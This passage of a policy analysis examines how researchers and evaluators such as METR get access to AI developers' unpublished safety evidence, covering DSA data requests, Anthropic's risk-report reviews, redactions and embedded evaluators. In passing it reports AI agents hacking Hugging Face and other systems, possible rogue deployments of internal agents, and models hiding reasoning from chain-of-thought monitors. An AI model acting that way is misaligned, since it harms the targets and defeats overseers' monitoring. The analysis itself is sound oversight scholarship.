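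The regulators' texts support a broader reading. Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants that they may request any type of data that meets the conditions. The Commission's examples in the delegated act include the results of tests on new features, and information about platforms' content moderation systems and processes. A policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, includes "internal documentation" in what researchers can request.

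The EU's Data Governance Act also offers some help, because it defines data as any digital representation of "acts, facts or information", which would plainly cover a memo on a company's server. The delegated act borrows that law's definition of a secure environment but not its definition of data. A researcher could argue that "data" should mean the same thing in both laws, and a platform could reply that the Commission knew of the definition and left it out.

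The TikTok case is weak evidence for the broad reading. Goanta and Iamnitchi asked for internal guidelines, which are clearly documents, and the five failings they list do not include asking for the wrong kind of material. But the regulator had plenty of other reasons to refuse and may never have considered whether documents qualify. The broad reading seems better, though no decision has yet confirmed it.

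### What researchers could ask of OpenAI

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers should therefore be able to apply from January 2027. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so Coimisiún na Meán will presumably decide on their requests.

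OpenAI could challenge the designation in court, but other companies have had little success. Peers notes that the online shops Zalando and Amazon both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed, and that the same court rejected a challenge by the pornography site Stripchat in October 2026. Amazon won a temporary delay to one of its duties, but a higher court overturned it.

The closest precedent is AlgorithmWatch's request about the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary, because newspapers that lose their readers may not survive. According to MLex's *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*, Google had sent the Commission a risk assessment of the summaries before launching them in the EU. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch complained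 that the assessment's details were "mysterious". The assessment is a safety document, and a researcher could try requesting it.

The same could be done with several of OpenAI's records, with very different chances of success:

| Record | Risk it bears on | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How often users click through from ChatGPT's answers to news sites | Media pluralism | Good prospects, since these are numbers about the search function |
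| Tests of how ChatGPT chooses sources on an election | Elections | Good prospects, since the Commission gives feature tests as an example |
| Log of changes to the filters on self-harm | Children and mental health | Fair, though OpenAI may say that the filters belong to the chat function |
| Tests of whether ChatGPT helps people make biological weapons | Public security and public health | Uncertain |
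| Prompts that get past the filters | The same | Secure environment at best, or success rates instead |
| Report on sabotage by a model that only OpenAI's staff use | None that clearly fits | Poor |

Research on the biological weapons tests would fairly easily meet the DSA's requirement to concern risks in the EU. Public security is on the law's list of systemic risks, which covers risks from the way people use a service as well as from its design. A weapon made with ChatGPT's help would threaten people in the EU as much as anyone else, and the Commission's decision on X suggests that the research need not concern the EU alone.

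The scope of the designation is a bigger obstacle. The Commission designated ChatGPT because of its search function, but ChatGPT may answer a request for laboratory instructions without searching the web. OpenAI could argue that such a conversation falls outside the designated service. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one of the service's "related systems", whose risks OpenAI also has to assess. They add that the model's design and training affect what people see when they do search. They have argued since 2023 for treating ChatGPT as a search engine, so they are inclined to read the designation broadly, but the wording gives them reasonable support.

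OpenAI's own risk assessment could decide whether a researcher's request succeeds. Article 40(4) also covers research into whether a company's measures against systemic risks work. If OpenAI tells the Commission that its filters keep ChatGPT from helping weapon-makers, a researcher can ask for the evidence, but if the assessment omits the subject, she first has to persuade the regulator that the risk belongs in it. This gives the company a reason to write a narrow assessment, although the auditor and the Commission may object.

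Timing may matter as much as scope. If OpenAI used every step of the procedure, a researcher who applied at the start of January 2027 could wait until late August, and by then OpenAI might have replaced the model she asked about. The test results would still show how the company had judged a risk, but they would come too late to influence the decision to release that model.

The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. Article 40 covers risks from a designated service, and a model that a company uses only internally is not part of such a service. Yet sabotage by a company's own models is the first threat Anthropic considers in its February risk report. Claude, Anthropic's model, is not on the Commission's list, so an outsider still needs the company's consent to read the unpublished parts of that report.

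## METR's reviews of unpublished risk reports

Anthropic has given that consent several times to METR, a non-profit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI are on track to lose control of it. In the year from October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports four times, assessed four companies together, and helped investigate a hacking incident at OpenAI. The terms varied a good deal, and METR usually published them with its findings.

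Developers do not pay METR for this work, so a developer that dislikes a review can't cut METR's fee, but it can decline to let METR back in. METR is funded by donations and takes none from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a lot of free access to the companies' models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

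### The first review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The report describes the work as practice for obligations Anthropic might later have under its own policy. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft, with the proposed redactions marked, and let the team question staff in a shared chat channel. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also received an internal critique of the report, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of Anthropic's danger thresholds.

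METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would rest on and asked the company to confirm or deny each. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything a researcher would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

A checklist like this deals with a problem the academics had at Meta, where staff reportedly answered precise questions truthfully but rarely volunteered anything. If a visitor asks Larkfield whether its filter failed in March, an employee can truthfully say no, because somebody had switched it off. If she asks Larkfield to confirm that the filter ran for every customer all year, the company has to disclose the nine days, refuse to answer or lie.

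To check the answers, METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read them and to let METR interview staff who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication METR had interviewed one person. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but a single interview is only weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

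A follow-up question had more effect, leading Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, for signs of bad intentions. This works less well if training has penalised suspicious reasoning, because the model may learn to leave it out of the text. Anthropic first told METR that its training had penalised such reasoning only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the extent might not have been negligible. METR attributed the first answer to miscommunication inside the company.

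METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but thought the company was too confident that it would have noticed a misaligned model. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Fixing problems is a good use of a review, but it hides from readers how weak the first draft was. In 2026 METR started to publish two reviews of each report, one of the version it first received and one of the revision. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the first version.

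### How METR judged the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions under four headings, and METR used the same four again in 2026:

- Scope: how much is missing, and what sort of thing is it?
- Justification: does the stated reason fit the missing text?
- Balance: does the company's legitimate interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing?
- Materiality: does the missing text bear on any point where the reviewer disagrees with the report?

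Suppose METR reads the half page of Larkfield's incident log that the company blacked out and labelled "public safety". METR can then tell readers whether the label fits. If the passage describes a trick for misusing Wren, METR can say that secrecy is reasonable without revealing the trick. If it records only that the filter was off, METR can say that the label is wrong.

The redactions in the 2025 report were small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and the state of some internal research. METR thought publishing these details would mostly help competitors, and it confirmed that the public version marked each redaction where it occurred.

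METR asked for one improvement. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, based partly on a redacted estimate of how much more computing power had gone into training it. At METR's suggestion, the public version mentioned that METR had received such an estimate, so readers could tell that the argument depended on a number they could not see. METR could not directly verify the number.

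The report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in March 2026, had five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one of those four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added the label "operational security". METR accepted all five on balance, but noted that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

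These corrections are small, which is mildly reassuring about the labels. But this method only covers text that a company wrote and then removed. Anthropic also told METR things in private that appeared in no version of the report, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included them.

The problem was larger in the next review, which covered a section on whether AI could automate research. That section had no redactions for METR to judge, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the section relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey. Larkfield could similarly avoid an awkward verdict on its half page by leaving the nine days out of the report.

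A reviewer can partly fix this by publishing what she learned in private. For example, the March review disclosed that an automated check for bad incentives in Anthropic's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had then looked at the unchecked tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic had told METR this in correspondence and allowed METR to publish it.

### The redaction statement

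Developers can also redact the reviewer's own text. In a redaction statement, the reviewer tells the public whether material was removed and whether her conclusions depended on it.

Suppose METR's draft reports that Larkfield's filter was off for nine days and concludes that its safeguards are unreliable, but Larkfield insists on removing any mention of the nine days. Readers would see a harsh opinion without supporting evidence and might reasonably ignore it, unless METR can add a redaction statement explaining that Larkfield removed evidence on which the conclusion depends. Readers still wouldn't know what happened in March, but a regulator or journalist could ask Larkfield about the missing evidence.

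When Anthropic checked the March 2026 review before publication, METR reworded one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor. METR disclosed the change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

The reviewer decides which redactions are important enough to mention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It adds that the companies did remove "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. A statement that nothing important was redacted therefore means that the reviewer thinks nothing essential is missing, and a reader with different concerns might disagree.

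The statement is most useful when the reviewer has an agreed right to make it. By November 2026 METR had that right at Anthropic, and used it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to report that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Who could stop publication

A redaction statement doesn't help if the developer can block the whole review, as Anthropic could in March, May and October 2026. METR accepted the veto because the process was still a pilot, and said it wanted to move towards terms that allowed only redactions.

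There is no sign that Anthropic has used its veto, but readers would not normally find out about a review that was never published. In March and May, however, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. If that review had then failed to appear, people would have asked why. This term does not disadvantage an honest developer, and it makes it much harder to veto a review without the public noticing.

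METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess the risk from the whole industry regularly, instead of waiting for companies to write reports it could criticise. The first such assessment was the Frontier Risk Report, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its own secrets could appear in public. METR then wrote a public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

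METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very robust. This finding was less comfortable than any in the earlier reviews, and no company could block it.

METR let each company withdraw at any point before the company approved the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could have left without the public ever knowing that it had taken part. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with them. One reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

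The main terms compare as follows:

| Work | What METR saw | Company's power over METR's text | What the company cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Full report, internal critique, test data, checklist answers, one interview | Check before publication, which both sides understood informally to be for leaks | Nothing |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Full report, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | Detail in one minor criticism |
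| Anthropic on automated research, May 2026 | Unpublished supplement, survey questions, material from the March review | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and unpublished information | Redaction of its own information, and silent exit | Some supporting detail |
| OpenAI hacking incident, August 2026 | Six days of work at OpenAI | Redaction | Nothing important, except where noted |
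| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |

The terms did not improve steadily. The last review in the table covered a section of Anthropic's August report, in which the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They had less material than METR's first reviewers had a year earlier. Anthropic could still have vetoed the result, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the job before Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would get access like an employee's, and their review came out five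 days after the announcement.

### A sound conclusion with weak support

The May 2026 review best shows what access to documents can add. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to Anthropic's report, none of them believed that the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

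METR obtained the questions. The lowest answer that an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, the survey would have produced the same summary. Employees also learned from the survey's introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. One table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, and this wording may have nudged people towards low answers.

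Five employees had initially given higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. The follow-up was already public, and METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

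METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible reports of it automating a scientific field, and METR had its own test results. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion. In the March review, too, METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been out for weeks without a major incident.

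This sort of evidence is only available after release. Someone reviewing a model before launch, or one used only inside the company, has to rely much more on the developer's argument and whatever tests she can run herself. The argument about Opus 4.6 would not have been good enough on its own.

### What a review like this can establish

A reviewer who reads a developer's full argument can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether the public summary matches the private record. It is harder to check whether the record itself is true. In 2025, METR accepted many of Anthropic's answers because it assumed good faith, and when it published the review it admitted that its practices would not work against a developer trying to game them.

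Larkfield could deceive METR simply by handing over an incident log with the nine days missing, confirming every item on the checklist, and leaving METR to interview employees who had never heard of the problem. METR would have no system records to compare with the log. The best protection would be an employee who knew what happened in March, saw the false answer and spoke up. That is a good reason to let staff read the checklist, but this protection depends on an employee taking a risk.

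The reviews have a better record of catching honest mistakes. METR's questions exposed the wrong answer about training and the miscounted survey. Preparing for a review can also uncover mistakes. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). So there is decent evidence that these reviews improve the work of a developer that wants to get things right, but no evidence yet that they would catch one that is cheating.

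Investigating a particular event might work better than reviewing a written argument, because investigators can look for facts that the company has not presented. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

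A month earlier, METR had published its own list of what such an investigation needs. Investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Six days is a short time for all of this, and the investigators called their work brief.

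OpenAI also influenced what they looked at. It defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) post about the report, although the report itself goes back to 26 June. The outside report concentrated on how the agents had worked together. The full account, from before the attack to the days after it, came from OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and included the embarrassing fact that the company had not noticed the breach for a week. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that. But outsiders should investigate why a company missed something, as with Larkfield's filter, and here the public mostly has the company's word.

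Even with better access, two careful people could read the same report and disagree about how much risk remains. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

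That makes it more important for a second person to be able to read it. METR sorts confidential information into six levels, and at the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). METR (2026) also disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, and believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either. But a researcher who doubts METR's reading of Anthropic's survey has nowhere to apply for access, whereas an economist who doubts a result from the US research data centers can apply to use the same records.

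## Evaluators working inside Anthropic

METR's early reviewers worked mostly from what Anthropic chose to send them. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei wanted every leading AI company to do the same, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison, mainly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

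### The terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started to receive this kind of access. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic no longer has the veto it held over earlier reviews, but it can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

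Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the evidence, like Larkfield's appendices, would help attackers or competitors if published. So it lets evaluators read the information and has them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

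Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things. Expertise includes knowing how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to accept its training. Independence means holding no shares in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally.

The consulting firm Accenture doesn't obviously meet that standard. Anthropic named it as the first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Its job is to attack the newest models in search of weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from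 a pooled fund or a government, but said that neither source of funding exists yet. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this, though Accenture still has a lot to lose by displeasing its client.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is taking part too, and Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

METR, unlike Accenture, takes no fee from Anthropic. Under the transparency approach it published in October, METR is free to issue a redaction statement with its findings to warn readers about gaps. However, neither METR's terms nor Anthropic's entitle readers to see the evidence.

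### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before the October announcement, and METR published the first results on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is roughly half a year's work for one person.

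The evaluators wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. If each model helps build the next, new dangers could arrive faster than anyone can test for them. Anthropic's February report focused on whether a model could replace human researchers altogether, and METR (2026) objected in May that research could accelerate substantially long before a model could do that.

METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed staff surveys, headcounts, figures on how employees used AI, and records of the computing power used for training. It also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Many employees use those models every day,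 so "employee-like" is a generous description of this project.

One of the most useful facts METR obtained was the date when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Outsiders usually date progress by public launches, but a model can help design its successor for months before its launch, and some models are never launched.

### How fast the models are improving

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the problem exactly and grade the answer. METR called the uncertainty high and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

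The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The score is now rising about 1.9 times as fast as it was before October 2025. METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

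Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Caution is also warranted because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look impressive, and because its newest models score so well on many benchmarks that they leave little room to measure improvement. However, the scores of the unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, though nobody outside the company could have checked this.

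METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, but stresses that this is a judgement. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. Anthropic's own staff disagree about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

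Employees' impressions of their own speed are a poor guide here. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. The gap between 12 and 2 could arise because AI speeds up researchers' work but not the computer time their experiments need. Suppose an experiment needs seven days of a researcher's work and then seven days of computer time. If AI makes her work 12 times faster, the experiment takes about seven and a half days instead of fourteen, which is not quite twice as fast. She may also spend the time she saves on weaker ideas.

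Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, had tried to answer a similar question from outside the company, using public figures. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was of similar quality, researchers' output had more than doubled under all his economic models. But, as with the polls, higher output may not mean that the AI models improve faster. METR needed the internal scores to measure how quickly the models were improving.

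### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish its broadest conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The main gaps look like this beside what readers did get:

| Question | What the public can read | What Anthropic removed |
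|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The trend in AECI scores and METR's overall estimate | Key intermediate measures |
| What is causing it? | METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% | Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning gains from better methods |
| Will it continue? | METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year | Details of bottlenecks, and forecasts |

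The last row shows the difficulty best. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, identifies the absence of obvious bottlenecks as one of the important findings. But readers cannot find out which bottlenecks METR considered, why it thought they could be overcome, or how much each stage of training has sped up.

METR's conclusion may still be right, and the published evidence has some value. She can examine the benchmark trend and decide for herself that the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to support much. But METR also relied on evidence she cannot see, and she cannot tell whether it should move her estimate towards 1.3 or towards 3.

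This matters more because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Another competent team might well have interpreted it differently. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential details that rivals could use to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but gave the same reason.

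The reason is plausible for some of the material. A rival that knew where Anthropic's bottlenecks are could use that knowledge to decide where to spend its money. The reason is less convincing for a total estimate of algorithmic progress, which would reveal how much progress Anthropic has made but not the methods it used. Even so, a rival that learned a large gain was possible might look harder for it.

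The public has an interest in this secrecy too. If the industry is moving dangerously fast, as Amodei argues, helping other developers catch up would make things worse. But Anthropic would also want to keep these details from its competitors if it cared only about profit. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

The explanation also applies only to readers who might pass the information on. It is a much stronger reason to keep the evidence off a website than to refuse a second team of researchers who would read it on Anthropic's computers, under the same rules as METR.

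Deeper access seems to have made this problem worse. METR's October review of the section on misalignment used only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic cut nothing from the review. The November team learned far more, but readers cannot see most of its best evidence. Evaluators who see more confidential material will probably reach better-informed conclusions, but they will also have more evidence they cannot share.

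### A factor of two

Readers can see part of what they lose by comparing two versions of Anthropic's August report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the public version that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Anthropic also acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

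METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator from the private figures, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

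Suppose Larkfield has promised stricter safeguards once Wren scores 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge. In its public report, Larkfield states that the score is below 50. In its private report, it gives the score as 49, give or take several points, and acknowledges that the true score may be above 50. The public statement is accurate, and Larkfield may believe it, but a reader might assume the score is 30 and see no reason to ask whether the safeguards should start now.

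In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had only the public wording would have had much less reason to suspect that.

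Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high does support the public wording. But trade secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving out the rest. The private wording and the figure of 1.97 are both public now, so by November Anthropic evidently did not think they would help a rival much. Readers waited nearly three months to learn of a doubt expressed in a single adjective, and they learned of it only because METR had seen the private text and was allowed to quote from it.

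### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee that covers business, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland. He asked for the complete METR report by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

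Anthropic replied by the deadline but refused to give the committee either the full report or the omitted passages. In her reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious, but that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

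White gave one general reason for all the redactions instead of explaining each one, so METR's table is still the best public guide to what is missing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

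Byrne's argument is stronger than White's. White's was about what rivals would do with the information, and a confidential copy need not reach them. Anthropic might also reasonably doubt whether a committee of politicians can keep a secret or interpret measures that confused the experts. White raised neither objection, and Anthropic could address both by letting the committee send a qualified adviser to read the report at the company's offices. The adviser could then tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence.

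### Depth and dependence

The assessment found things that METR could not have learned from outside, and some of them were awkward for Anthropic. That is some evidence that working inside the company had not made METR timid, but it is not strong evidence, because much of the assessment agreed with what Anthropic's leaders already thought. In September, Amodei had named AI's growing role in building new AI as his first concern, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The finding that research had sped up supported what Anthropic was already saying publicly. The finding about the warning threshold is better evidence of independence, since it suggests that the company may have been slow to notice that it had reached its own threshold.

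Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with people who work for them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. The complaint is fair. Before or during the assessment, for example, one member of the November team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work.

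Ties between evaluators and developers seem hard to avoid entirely. Few people can interpret a frontier developer's training records, and most of them have worked for a developer, want to, or know someone who does. Excluding everyone with a connection might leave evaluators who are independent but easy to fool. Disclosing ties helps, as does having more than one organisation carry out evaluations.

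Anthropic decides which evaluators to invite, and only groups that accept its right to redact will come. Inviting more organisations would not fix this. An evaluator that insisted on publishing its evidence would presumably not be given access, so the public may hear mainly from those most willing to accept secrecy. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis when its main inputs are secret.

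Anthropic also showed during the stay how easily it can narrow an evaluation. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but a developer's spending on safety is one of the things that outsiders most want to verify, and METR could only report that the check had not happened. Meta's academics were in a similar position when the company refused them data on who follows whom.

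METR points out that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A group that has spent months getting to know a company's records has more to lose by offending the company than a reviewer who gets one document by e-mail.

Working on the premises makes leaks less likely, because fewer secrets need to leave the building if evaluators use Anthropic's equipment. METR has had two security incidents that it considers near misses. In March 2026 thieves stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an opening that METR had accidentally left exposed. According to METR (2026), its staff refer to unreleased models only by code names, even among themselves. The drawback of using Anthropic's equipment, as with Vidi's logs, is that Anthropic can presumably see which files evaluators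 open.

On balance, the arrangement is a real improvement on sending METR a finished report, because the evaluators can look for facts that nobody chose to show them. But six people are very few for a company of this size, and they can do this work only as long as Anthropic consents. A bank, by contrast, cannot send its supervisors away when they become inconvenient. Amodei has promised that the access will be ongoing, but no law yet obliges Anthropic to keep that promise.

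## What AI laws require developers to show, and to whom

METR has read Anthropic's unpublished evidence only because Anthropic allowed it, but some disclosure is compulsory. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, and three serious bills were before the US Congress in early December 2026. The EU's law requires developers to show regulators the most. The EU, California and New York laws do not give independent researchers a right to read what developers have not published. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get some data, but only from large platforms and search engines such as ChatGPT.

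### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

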